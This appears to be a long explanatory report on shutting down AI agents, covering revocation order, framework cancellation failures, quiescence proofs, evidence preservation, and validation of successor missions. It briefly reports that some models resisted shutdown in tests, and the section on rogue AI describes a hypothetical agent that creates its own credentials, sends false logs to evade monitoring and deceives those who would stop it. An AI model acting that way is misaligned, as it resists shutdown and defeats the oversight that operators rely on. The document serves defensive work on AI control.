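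A stop can also cover more than the evidence supports. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US court blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the regulator had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. A company that finds a fault in one agent has good reason to suspend every mission that uses the same model, since, as the World Economic Forum points out, one flaw in a shared model can affect all of a company's agents at once. But it should examine each mission before ending it.

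### Missions that people depend on

Stopping the invoice agent is safe because the invoices can wait, but stopping other systems can itself cause harm. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. As Perez recounts, its engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

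Anyone who may suspend a mission therefore needs to know what the agent is keeping under control. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they banned new flights immediately but let aircraft already in the air land at their next planned stop. By default, *TERMINATE.md* requires an abrupt halt that abandons all unfinished work, which would be the wrong model for a mission where the agent is keeping something under control.

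Suppose a council's agent assigns carers to 300 elderly people each morning. If nobody else can do it, stopping the agent would cause people to miss meals and medicines, and V might be $1.5 million. With H at $2 million, the council would keep an agent with a 70% chance of causing serious harm under the cost rule. The arithmetic is correct, but the council should never have let itself become so dependent on the agent. A fallback that reduced V to $40,000 would bring the threshold back to 2%.

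The fallback could be as simple as a printed copy of yesterday's rota, a list of the people who need medicine, and staff who know how to phone the carers. The council should prepare it before the agent starts work and have staff practise a day without the agent every few months, or they will forget how to do the work themselves. If people couldn't manage the whole rota, the council could also have a second, simpler agent validated in advance for a separate mission with a short end date.

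A fallback also lets the council end the mission on an absolute ground without abandoning anyone. If the agent has been choosing carers by a forbidden method, its mission has to end even though 300 people rely on it, but staff can take over the rota that morning. Once the immediate danger has passed, the council still has to check on anyone whose visit the agent missed.

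## Stopping the agent and proving that it has stopped

After the finance manager ends the invoice agent's mission, the agent may still have valid tokens, running sub-agents and half-finished actions in several systems. Someone has to find and close all of these, then show that none remain. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so stopping the agent must not depend on its cooperation.

### The order of the steps

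The following order for a shutdown draws on several recent proposals:

1. Block new authority. The authorization server marks the mission "revoked" and issues no more tokens under it, either to the agent or to its sub-agents.
2. Install fences. A fence is a check in a system that receives the agent's actions, and it refuses anything sent under the ended authority. The accounting system and the email server each need one.
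3. Revoke credentials. Administrators withdraw those that the agent already holds, including any it created for itself.
4. Reach sub-agents and scheduled jobs. Administrators stop every sub-agent that has no other valid source of authority, and cancel timers, queued messages and automatic retries that could restart the work.
5. Settle in-flight actions, which are actions that the agent started before the stop and that can still take effect after it. Staff find out what happened to each one.
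6. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the agent's logs, memory, instructions and outputs to storage that neither the agent nor its team can change.
7. Notify third parties, such as suppliers who have dealt with the agent.
8. Remove the identity. Administrators close the agent's account, shut down its process for good and delete whatever the company doesn't need to keep.

Administrators block new authority first because otherwise the agent could fetch new tokens as fast as they revoked the old ones. They put up fences before revoking individual credentials because one fence can cover every token issued under the mission, while they have to track down separate keys one at a time.

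In an emergency, different people can work on different steps at once. Suppliers may also need early notice, because the agent may keep its apparent authority until they receive it. But nobody should delete anything before someone has copied it.

### Why a stop command is not enough

Developers usually build agents with a framework, which is ready-made software with controls for pausing, cancelling or timing out a run. A manager who cancels a run would reasonably assume that nothing more will happen. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested that assumption on six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The first tests used small scripted workflows without an AI model, so any failure came from the framework.

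In all six frameworks, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool was running on a separate thread that the framework had started but couldn't interrupt.

Approval pauses failed in five of the six frameworks. Suppose the invoice agent, in the same step, asks the finance manager to approve a correction and emails the supplier about it. The framework pauses the correction but sends the email anyway. If the manager then rejects the correction, the supplier has already read about it. CrewAI avoided this fault only because it asks for human feedback after an action instead of pausing for approval before it.

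The fault was consistent across 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows. All 577 actions that ran alongside the pause in the same step took effect during the pause, but none of the 694 actions that were in a later step or waiting for the approval did.

Khan then ran four AI models in LangGraph on three tasks that tend to produce such steps. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. This happened whenever a model combined the two actions in one step, which the DeepSeek model never did.

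The overall rate of 18% applies to tasks that Khan chose for this purpose. On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude mostly made changes one at a time. This reduces the risk, but the company can't rely on it, because the fault could return with a different task or model.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that has to release each action before it takes effect. SoundGate holds an action until a person decides on it, and blocks any action that a person has rejected or that it has already released. It also blocks everything from a cancelled run, which makes it a fence. When the 1,200 live runs went through SoundGate, no action took effect during a pause. SoundGate also blocked every failure that Khan had measured in the six frameworks, and added about a millisecond to each change.

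This protection covers only actions that pass through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect the email tool to it, emails still go out. Khan also tested operating-system rules that let the agent's tools connect only to the gate. Under those rules, a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time the agent uses it, so the developer finds out before anything goes wrong.

More reliable workflow software doesn't solve the problem by itself. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine designed to resume long tasks after crashes. It didn't repeat completed actions after a restart, but actions could still take effect during a pause or after a cancellation.

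### How much can happen after revocation

Suppose the accounting system has no fence and checks only whether a token is valid. The invoice agent's tokens last 300 seconds, and it posts two entries a minute at the $500 limit. If the agent fetched a token just before the finance manager revoked the mission, it could still post

5 minutes × 2 entries × $500 = $5,000.

If the revocation is equally likely to come at any point in a token's life, the average is half that, or $2,500. Tokens that last 60 seconds would cut the maximum to $1,000. But the agent would need 60 an hour and would use up the sample mission's 200 rounds in 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the company would have to raise that limit. A fence is more effective. If the accounting system started refusing the agent's entries ten seconds after the revocation, the agent could post at most one entry in that time.

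The sum is larger if sub-agents can post entries with their own tokens. It is also correct only if the accounting system enforces the $500 limit and entries post immediately. If the agent has queued a batch of entries for midnight and the queue doesn't check the token again, the entries will post long after the token has expired. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that a token may also have been used to create other tokens before it was revoked.

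A revocation message can also be received without stopping the agent. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a network in which eight gateways checked an agent's calls. Two relay servers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. They then cut the connection between one relay and its gateways. That relay still stored the revocation and confirmed receipt, but its four gateways never got it. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of the agent's 225 calls took effect.

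The proportion reflects how the team divided the calls between gateways, so it doesn't estimate how often such faults occur. More importantly, the sender saw a successful delivery every time. The team also tested the fault with a live agent that chose its own actions. The gateways let through 344 calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases. When every gateway had applied the revocation, they denied all 31 of the agent's later calls.

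Under the team's standard, a revocation is complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it now refuses the agent and a separate check of the affected systems has found no new changes over a set period. The company should therefore treat "message received" as only a step toward completion.

### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang propose a way to prove that an ended approval can't cause anything further. They call this condition root-scoped quiescence, where the root is, in this case, the company's approval of the invoice mission. Quiescence means that no new action can take effect under that approval, even if the same agents are still busy with work that somebody else approved.

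For the invoice agent, the protocol would work as follows:

1. The authorization server makes the cut. In a single operation it retires the approval, stops issuing authority under it, and freezes two lists. One list names every system that the mission could reach, and the other names every message already on its way between those systems.
2. The server works out which tasks depend on the retired approval. If a sub-agent has another valid source of authority, it can continue the same task, but only after the server has checked the other authority and recorded the switch. The sub-agent can't use the switch to gain wider permissions.
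3. Each receiving system installs its own fence. An action may slip through between the cut and the fence, in which case the system has to produce a receipt that shows exactly what it accepted and when.
4. The systems account for every message on the frozen list. Each message has a unique number and must end in one of three ways: a listed system accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
5. Each system signs a report on its fence, its unfinished work and its messages. A verifier, which is a separate program, combines the reports and gives a verdict.

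The fourth step deals with instructions still in transit, which separate checks would miss. The agent's server can correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and the accounting system that it has nothing left to process, while an instruction to post an entry is travelling between them. Matching individual numbers is safer than comparing totals, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal.

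The verifier can return three verdicts:

- Quiescent means that every system on the list has reported, every fence is in place, and the verifier has accounted for every task and message.
- Not quiescent means that the verifier has evidence of something still open, such as a batch of entries waiting for midnight. The company has to close it and run the check again.
- Indeterminate means that the verifier has found nothing open but lacks some of the evidence. For example, an outside service may offer no way to ask about unfinished work.

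Waiting doesn't turn either of the last two verdicts into the first. If an outside service never answers, the company has to keep the verdict indeterminate and assume the agent may still be able to act through that service.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases. In the main comparison, a worker process had already scheduled an action when the stop began. In the two cases where the controller only cancelled the task, the worker acknowledged the cancellation but the action still took effect. The action also took effect in the one case with a cut but no fence. In the two cases with both a cut and a fence, the receiving system rejected the action. It rejected the action again after a restart, and when a process with out-of-date information tried to act.

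All 17 cases ended as the protocol predicted. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that the team had altered to hide an error.

The tests ran on a local system with dummy actions, so they are good evidence that the logic works but don't show how it would perform with real banks, email services or cloud platforms. The proof also depends on a complete list of systems. If nobody knows that the agent opened an account with a file-sharing service, the verifier can return "quiescent" while that account stays open. The verdict covers only future actions, so the company still has to deal with any false entries the agent posted before the stop.

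Many real shutdowns would probably get a verdict of indeterminate. The Model Context Protocol, which is widely used to connect agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, both treat cancellation as a request and don't guarantee that the work has stopped. A company can still use the verdict to find out which suppliers can't confirm a stop, and ask them for a better method before it approves the next mission.

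### Actions with an unknown outcome

When a company stops an agent, it may not know whether some of the actions in progress went through. Suppose an agent sends a $400 refund, the connection fails before the bank replies, and the company then ends the mission. If someone sends the refund again, the customer may get $800. If the company assumes the refund failed and spends the money on something else, the account may be $400 short.

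In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) compared four ways to recover from this. They tested each on 42 simulated refund histories, which included lost replies, delayed payments and permissions that ended halfway through. Some of the simulated payment services recognised repeated requests, some only let the company look up past requests, and some did neither.

| What the system does after an interruption | Histories handled correctly | Main failure |
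|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund again under the old approval | 30 of 42 | Duplicate refunds |
| Checks that it still has permission, then sends again | 36 of 42 | Duplicate refunds |
| Sends again with the same reference number | 31 of 42 | Duplicates where the service didn't recognise the number, and refunds sent without current permission |
| Looks up the first refund, records it if confirmed, and never sends again | 42 of 42 | None, but six outcomes stayed unknown |

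The results were the same on LangGraph and Temporal. Checking current permission didn't prevent duplicates because a system can still have permission to send a refund it has already sent.

The fourth method suits a terminated mission best, because nobody has authority to send anything under that mission. Staff look up each unfinished action. If the bank confirms the refund, they record it. If the bank has no record of the refund, they can't assume it failed, because a delayed request may still go through. They should keep the $400 set aside until the bank confirms that the request can no longer succeed.

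To do this, someone needs permission to look up past actions after the agent has lost permission to take new ones. Marla and Bhatnagar gave their recovery process a separate read-only permission that stayed in force after the revocation. The company could give the same permission to a member of the finance team rather than leave it with the agent.

This small study tested one kind of action without a real bank, and the same team wrote the recovery methods and the program that scored them. A perfect score on 42 histories therefore doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, but the failures of the other three methods are good reasons not to resend.

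### Securing the evidence before deleting anything

The company can usually correct a mistake in the first five steps, because those steps block or disable things without deleting them. But it can't recover a deleted log, which lists what the agent sent and to whom. Staff need the log to settle unfinished actions and decide which suppliers to notify, investigators need it to find the cause of a failure, and the person who hears an appeal needs it to judge whether the termination was right.

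Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, proposes that an organisation start by freezing a system's "decision footprint". This includes its outputs, decision logs and alerts, snapshots of its data, and a timeline that connects decisions to the actions that followed. For an AI agent, the organisation should also include the agent's memory, instructions, model version, and messages exchanged with sub-agents.

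Killing the agent's process may erase evidence such as its task list and current conversation. Once the fences are in place, an administrator can pause the process and copy its contents before shutting it down. If the agent is still causing harm and the fences aren't ready, the administrator should kill the process even if that evidence is lost. Someone should also switch off automatic deletion, because a system that keeps logs for 30 days could erase them during a longer investigation.

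Because the agent's own account of events isn't enough, the company should also copy the logs of the accounting system, the email server and the authorization server, which the agent couldn't edit, and take a digital fingerprint of each copy. Many companies would have gaps in these records. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that only 49% of organisations can audit every action their agents take.

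The agent's identity is removed last for a similar reason. Other systems' logs refer to the agent by its account, so if someone has erased the account, investigators may not be able to tell which agent made an entry. The archived state that Kushwaha proposes avoids this problem. South recommends SCIM, a standard for creating and closing accounts across many systems, for managing agents centrally. With it, a company could close the agent's accounts from one place, as long as the agent never opened any elsewhere.

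### How many companies can revoke access in one step

Most companies can't yet cut off an agent's access quickly. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 214 leaders that Gather ran in November for the company NewCore. Two out of three couldn't cut off access in a single move.

Most of the companies surveyed let an agent log in as the employee it acts for. Revoking that login would also lock out the employee, so an administrator may hesitate to do it. South argues that an agent should instead identify itself as a separate party and prove that it acts on someone's behalf. The company could then revoke the agent's access without affecting the employee's.

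Companies that had named an owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a single off switch. The survey can't show whether naming owners led to the off switches, and well-run companies may have both. An owner still helps in a shutdown because the administrator knows whom to ask about the agent's accounts and scheduled jobs.

A single switch also works only for agents the company knows about. Most of the leaders were confident they could list every agent at their company. Six in ten of those confident leaders had found an agent in the past year that their security team hadn't approved or didn't know about.

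Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports a lower figure from a Salt Security survey, which asked whether companies could interrupt agents automatically. That is harder than having a person do it. In the same survey, only 12.5% fully tracked what their agents did. The two surveys measure different things and come from companies with an interest in the subject, so neither figure is precise, but both suggest that most companies would have to improvise to stop an agent.

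A company can run a drill to test how well it can stop an agent. It could give a test agent a few accounts, a sub-agent and a scheduled job, then time how long the administrator on duty takes to stop everything.

### What remains after the agent has gone

Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for what an AI system leaves behind in an organisation after its withdrawal. The paper describes six kinds:

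- distorted data, such as labels that the system attached to people or cases
- routines that still assume the system's outputs exist
- human skills that staff have lost
- harm to particular people that nobody has put right
- responsibility for repairs that nobody has accepted
- lasting damage to public trust

The invoice agent could leave several effects behind after it stops. If it marked some suppliers as "low risk", staff may keep checking them less carefully. The bookkeepers who used to match invoices may have left or forgotten how.

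In Frimpong's best-documented example, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and in more than 1,600 cases youth-protection services took children from their homes. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, well over a year after the system's last use. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

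That system scored claims and was not an AI agent, and officials' decisions caused much of the harm. The case is still good evidence that switching off a system doesn't repair what people did with its outputs. Evidence about private companies is thinner. Frimpong also discusses a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after it learned to mark down women, but acknowledges that no public record shows whether it influenced Amazon's later hiring.

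Contracts also outlast an agent, although they are not among the six kinds. If the invoice agent agreed to a $300 credit with a supplier while it had the authority, ending the mission doesn't cancel the credit. The company should list such commitments and name a person to honour or renegotiate each one. It should also look for subscriptions the agent started, or it will keep paying for them.

People may also have relied on the agent's work, such as a manager who used its totals in a budget or loan application. Those totals are probably fine if the mission ended only because the company dropped the project. But if the agent was posting false entries, someone has to find the documents that used them and tell their recipients.

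Frimpong turns these concerns into a 13-step protocol for withdrawing an AI system. Besides freezing the records, the organisation reviews failures, checks its data and routines, gives affected people a way to challenge past decisions, and names an officer responsible for the remaining risks. Nobody has yet tested the protocol in practice.

The main objection, which Frimpong also raises, is that an organisation that follows the protocol honestly produces evidence that others could use against it. Frimpong therefore doubts that many would adopt it voluntarily. Regulators or large customers would have to require it, and the law would have to give some protection to organisations that report their own failures in good faith. Aviation already protects incident reports in this way.

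### When the operator cannot or will not stop the agent

Everything so far assumes that the organisation running the agent wants to stop it and is able to. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, examine what the US authorities could do otherwise. They describe six responses, from the most precise to the least:

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
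|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or operator | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Revoke credentials or disconnect the agent from the network | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers that the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building's computers | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
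| Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection is enough to keep the agent online |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The paper illustrates this with an imaginary agent that a mid-sized firm adapts for commercial cyber operations and runs on rented computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer of the underlying model has no control over the firm's version and can't shut it down.

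Earlier responses can fail because a company is unwilling or unable to act, has lost control of its own systems, or can't agree with others quickly enough that the situation is serious. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable agent could deliberately cause any of these failures, for example by deceiving the people who would order the stop.

If a private company refuses to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. A judge could order a data centre operator to switch off the computers, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere while the court considered the matter. Cutting the power is an even weaker option. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly, and they cite two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would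 Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) adds that the rules for the grid don't provide for such an urgent disconnection.

The white paper covers only US law and describes the problem without proposing a solution. It also acknowledges that cutting the power probably won't work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than the authorities can find it.

Many companies hire another firm to run their agents, and that firm could go bankrupt, stop answering or dispute the termination. The company should therefore keep the mission record and the controls that refuse the agent's requests in its own systems, so that it can use them without the firm's help. It can also sign a contract in advance with the firm and the data centre that requires the data centre to disconnect the agent on the company's instruction. Without that contract, the company may have to ask a court to order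 the disconnection while the agent is still running.

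## Why a restart needs a new approval

After a termination, the company usually still has the code, instructions, model access and everything else it needs to run the invoice agent again. The quickest way to restart it would be to change the mission record from "revoked" back to "active", but McGuinness's draft does not allow this. Hardt's draft, which is exploratory and expired in October, also rules out reactivating a mission that has reached a final state.

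Restarting an agent does not count as approving its mission again. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes Nvidia's OpenShell, which runs agents in a closed environment. Whenever someone restarts that environment, OpenShell issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones. This helps if an attacker has stolen the old credentials, but it also means that a restarted agent can have working credentials without a new approval.

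Resuming a suspended mission is simpler than restarting a terminated one because the original approval still exists. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, calls for checking identity and permissions again before work resumes. It also doesn't automatically resend requests that the system rejected during the suspension. After a termination, there is no approval left to check, so someone has to grant a new one.

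### Five states and no way out of the last

Kushwaha gives the most explicit argument for a final ending. The draft concerns agents' identities, but its reasoning applies equally well to missions. It gives each identity one of five states:

| State | What it means | Where it can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Established | The account exists but the agent can't log in yet | Active or archived |
| Active | The agent can work | Suspended, quarantined or archived |
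| Suspended | An administrator has paused the agent | Active, quarantined or archived |
| Quarantined | Investigators have frozen the agent and its record | Suspended or archived, or active with special approval |
| Archived | The agent has permanently lost its authority | Nowhere |

A system that follows the draft must reject any other change and record who made each permitted change and when. An end date is weaker than archiving because the system should treat an agent whose end date has passed as suspended, so an administrator could bring it back by entering a later date.

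Kushwaha's first reason for making the archive final is that restoring an agent could silently bring back authority that someone had withdrawn for cause. Suppose the company archived the invoice agent because it was hiding mismatches. A year later, a new administrator with a backlog of invoices finds the account and restores it with its old permissions, without anyone checking whether the fault is still there. A restore command that required an investigation and a second signature would be safer, but it would involve most of the steps of a new approval.

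The second reason is that restoring the account would break the link between a continuous identity and its audit history. The history would stay under one account, but that account may come back with a different model and different instructions. An auditor would then read the history of two agents as if it were one. Kushwaha recommends creating a new identity and leaving the archived record unchanged.

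To reactivate the old mission, the company would also have to remove the shutdown fences that block actions sent under it. A delayed $400 refund from before the stop could then go through. A successor mission has a different identifier, so the old fences can stay in place permanently.

### The case for allowing restoration

Kushwaha's draft takes four of its five states from ISO/IEC 24760-1 but deliberately departs from the standard on restoration. According to the draft, the ISO standard lets an organisation restore an archived identity. The OpenID Foundation's draft commands for managing accounts accordingly include one for restoring an account.

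Restoring an old account makes sense for people. An employee who returns after two years away is still the same person, and reopening the account keeps their training and access history in one place. A second account could hide a warning recorded on the first. Some of this also applies to agents. Kushwaha's rule covers planned retirements as well as withdrawals for cause, and bringing back an agent that retired with a clean record doesn't restore authority that anyone withdrew for cause.

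Banning restoration outright is safer than allowing it only after a planned retirement. Kushwaha's draft distinguishes the two kinds of ending only by a "reason" field, which is optional and has no standard vocabulary, so a blank or careless entry could let a dangerous agent be restored. The ban causes little inconvenience if companies use the archive sparingly. If the invoice agent works for a few weeks every quarter, the company can suspend its identity between quarters and approve a separate mission each time.

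### How web certificates handle it

For comparison, the authorities that issue web security certificates can either suspend them or revoke them permanently. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real website, and the authority that issued it puts it on a public list when it suspends or revokes it. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) sets out the general internet standard for these lists, RFC 5280. Each entry can give a reason, such as a stolen key, a withdrawn privilege or a "certificate hold". *X509RevocationReason.cs*, a file in Microsoft's .NET source code, defines a hold as a temporary suspension that may end in a return to service or in permanent revocation. The authority can take an unexpired certificate off the list only by lifting a hold, so it can't reverse a revocation for a stolen key.

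Certificates for public websites have stricter rules. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which bind the authorities that issue these certificates, ban holds and require every revocation to stay on the list until the certificate has expired. A website owner whose certificate is revoked has to get a new one.

Without a hold, a certificate that someone has reported stays valid until the authority revokes it. The authority has 24 hours to investigate and give a preliminary report. It must then revoke the certificate within 24 hours or five days of the original report, depending on the reason for revocation. An agent could do a lot of harm in that time. At two entries a minute, the invoice agent could post 2,880 in a day. The general standard, which has both a reversible hold and a final revocation, is therefore the better model for agents.

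The comparison with certificates is less helpful for judging how much work a restart takes. Replacing a certificate is a routine job that software can largely do by itself, whereas validating an agent again may take weeks.

### What a successor mission needs

A successor mission needs its own identifier. In McGuinness's draft, the server gives each mission a long random identifier that it must never reuse. In Hardt's draft, the identifier is a digital fingerprint of the approved text, so approving the same text twice would produce the same identifier. Hardt recommends adding something unique, such as the time. A company should insist on this for a successor, because other systems might otherwise mistake the new mission for the terminated one and refuse it, or mistake the terminated mission for the new one.

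A restart also needs its own approval. McGuinness calls a mission that gives an agent wider permissions than it had a "successor Mission", and requires a new approval for it. It would be odd to require less for a restart, when the previous mission has ended.

Finally, the record should link to the terminated mission. McGuinness's draft leaves room for such a link, which the server would store when it creates the record and nobody could change later. The link is optional, but a company should make it compulsory and include the reason for the termination, because the reason determines what the successor has to prove:

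- If the mandate had gone, someone with the right to do so has to grant a new one.
- If the purpose was forbidden, the new mission has to leave out the forbidden part, unless the law has changed.
- If the purpose was corrupted, the company needs evidence that the fault has not carried over.

Kushwaha's sample reason codes include "authorityRevoked" and "endOfLife" but none for a forbidden or corrupted purpose, so the company would have to add one. McGuinness lets each company decide how long to keep records after a mission ends. The company should keep the old record for at least as long as any successor is running, because a link to a deleted record would be useless.

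The successor mission doesn't always need a new agent. If the finance manager ended the old mission because the project was on hold, the same invoice agent can take up the new mission. But if the company archived the agent's identity, it has to create another agent.

### Renaming, copying and replacing the agent

A team could try to avoid a new validation by renaming the terminated agent and proposing it as a different one. It could also run a copy made before the termination or restore an earlier version. Any of these could also happen unintentionally, since an agent that can change its own code may produce copies and replacements during its normal work.

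Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose a way to keep such changes from recreating authority. Every version of an agent gets a unique marker and also carries the markers of all its ancestors, back to the original grant. If version g descends from version p, its set of markers is

A(g) = A(p) ∪ {g's own marker}.

A central ledger keeps a list of revoked markers, and nobody can remove entries from it. A version may act only if none of its markers is on the list.

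Suppose the invoice agent's original grant has the marker R. Version 2 replaces version 1 and later splits into versions 3 and 4. Version 4 then carries the markers R, 1, 2 and 4. Renaming a version doesn't change its markers. If the company revokes marker 3, only version 3 stops. If it revokes marker 1, versions 2, 3 and 4 all lose their authority, even if one was offline at the time, because the ledger checks the markers again whenever a version tries to act.

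Copying can also multiply an agent's authority. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors. A system that checks each successor separately would let each spend 100, for a total of 200. Under the proposal, the successors have to share what the original had left. If the original had already spent 60, they could spend at most 40 between them. Restoring an old version doesn't bring back a spent budget either. The restored version counts as a new version, even if its files are identical to the old ones, and needs fresh evidence and authorization.

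The proposal also allows a new start, which Zhu and Wang call an independent re-root. No version under the old grant may still be active. Someone the proposer doesn't control has to issue the new grant, and independent evidence has to support it. The team may reuse the old code, but old revocations stay on the list, and relabelling an old grant doesn't count as a new start. These conditions are close to those for a successor mission.

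Zhu and Wang ran 32 test cases through each of two versions of their prototype. Both versions made the expected decision every time, allowing 28 requests and refusing 36 across the 64 runs. They got the same decisions with agents from two public projects on self-modifying software. This is good evidence that the rules work when the ledger has a record of every version of an agent and checks every important action.

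It is much weaker evidence against someone who hides a copy from the ledger. If an engineer moves the agent's files to another server and registers them as an unrelated agent with its own grant, the copy has none of the old markers. The prototype also doesn't verify who sends it a request, and the proposal doesn't try to judge whether two different programs do the same thing.

The server could use McGuinness's fingerprints to flag a proposal whose permissions match those of a terminated mission. The fingerprint of a mission's permissions doesn't depend on the mission's identifier, so two missions with identical permissions on the same server have the same fingerprint. A team could evade this check by lowering a limit from $500 to $499, so it would catch careless teams but not determined ones. The approver should also ask the team to declare in writing which code, memory and instructions came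 from an earlier mission. If the declaration is false, the approver has good reason to withdraw the new mandate.

### Whether a final ending makes people hide faults

The main objection to permanent endings is that they give people a reason to hide problems. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for supervising robots and other autonomous systems, argues that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent will try to avoid detection instead of correcting the fault. Eide and Holt give no data on how often this happens, and they say nobody has validated the framework empirically. The worry is still reasonable, because a team whose agent saves it weeks of work has little reason to report something that could end the mission for good.

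Eide and Holt want a clearly defined process for returning systems to service. For a revoked system, that process includes full re-certification under current conditions before it is switched back on. A successor mission offers the same kind of route.

A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Let R be what the team loses by reporting a fault, q the chance that someone else finds the fault if the team hides it, and S the extra penalty for having hidden it. A team that cares only about its own costs will report the fault if q × (R + S) > R, which is the same as

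S > R × (1 − q) / q.

Suppose q is 25%. If termination means permanently losing work worth $400,000, the penalty has to exceed $1.2 million. If the team can apply for a successor at a total cost of $40,000, the penalty only has to exceed $120,000. If the company could reinstate the old mission for $5,000, the penalty would only have to exceed $15,000.

A route to a new approval therefore greatly reduces the incentive to hide faults but doesn't remove it, and reinstatement does better on this measure alone. But the company has other ways to get honest reports. If independent logs raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a penalty above $10,000 would be enough to discourage hiding a fault, even if reporting it cost the team $40,000. The company could also pay for the new validation from a central budget, so that the team doesn't have to pay for reporting a fault. Most reports should cost the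 team far less than $40,000 anyway, because a repairable fault normally leads only to a suspension.

The team also has to believe that a route to a successor mission exists. Eide and Holt argue that the recovery process should be specified as clearly as the process for taking authority away. If a company has never approved a successor mission, or can't tell a team how long an application takes, the team will probably behave as if a successor mission were impossible.

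### Termination by mistake

False alarms are more serious when an ending is final. Eide and Holt note that if a robot's worst test score permanently limited what it could do, a faulty sensor would eventually restrict it for no reason. If one reading in 1,000 is false, the chance of at least one false reading in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Eide and Holt would set a bad reading aside until a second reading or a check of its source confirms it. If the second reading had the same error rate and was independent of the first, the chance of a false confirmation over the same period would fall to about 0.1%. Two readings from the same faulty sensor would give much less protection.

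Mistakes are best corrected during the appeal, while the mission is still suspended or quarantined, but some will be noticed too late. Suppose an administrator revokes the wrong mission at 10:00 and notices at 10:01. An undo button would be a poor fix even though nothing about the agent has changed in that minute, because other systems may already have acted on the revocation, and someone would have to decide which terminations count as mistakes. A team that disagrees with a termination will be inclined to call it a mistake.

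A quick successor mission is a better way to correct a mistaken revocation. The approver signs a new record with the same permissions and a link to the old one, and a second person confirms that the revocation was an error and that the agent is unchanged. The company's existing test results still apply to the agent, so the new validation could rely on them and take less than an hour. Zhu and Wang, however, would require fresh evidence even for an identical copy. If people depend on the agent, as with the council's care visits, staff can use the fallback in the meantime.

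The same quick route works when an impostor ended the mission, such as someone posing as the finance manager. The company never withdrew its mandate, so only the record needs replacing. But the successor should go through the full process when the dispute is about judgement. If an engineer later disagrees with the company's decision that a fault was beyond repair, the engineer may be wrong.

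## The steps of the new validation

No law or standard prescribes a procedure for a new validation, so the one below combines parts of several existing schemes. An applicant supplies the evidence, and a validator, the person or body responsible for judging it, decides whether it is good enough for the applicant to move on to the next step.

Suppose the company ended the invoice agent's mission on 16 November 2026 because the agent was hiding mismatches and nobody could trace everything the fault had affected. The head of accounts payable now wants a rebuilt agent to resume the work.

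| Step | Dates for the invoice agent | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 7 December 2026 | The validator returns it |
| Proof that the old mission is closed | 7–11 December | The applicant closes whatever is still open |
| Cause of the termination | 14 December | The applicant replaces every suspect part or gives up |
| Fresh case for the purpose | 16 December | Bookkeepers do the work |
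| Changes made | 17 December – 8 January 2027 | The applicant completes the list before any tests |
| Independent tests | 11–22 January | The applicant fixes the fault and starts a new series |
| Shadow mode | 25 January – 5 February | The agent goes back to testing |
| Supervised trial | 8–26 February | The trial stops and the search for the cause reopens |
| Audit | 1–5 March | The applicant fills the gaps or withdraws |
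| Approval, with limits and an end date | 8 March | The approver refuses or adds conditions |
| Wider limits, in stages | From 5 April | The limits stay as they are or become tighter |

### Existing schemes and which of them are binding

The closest model is the four-stage recovery process that Eide and Holt propose for robots. The robot starts in shadow mode, where it proposes actions and a person confirms each important one before it happens. It then works under full human oversight for a set period and on a set list of tasks. Next, an audit covers the robot's record, the root cause of the failure and the repair. The last stage is revalidation, which for a revoked robot means full re-certification.

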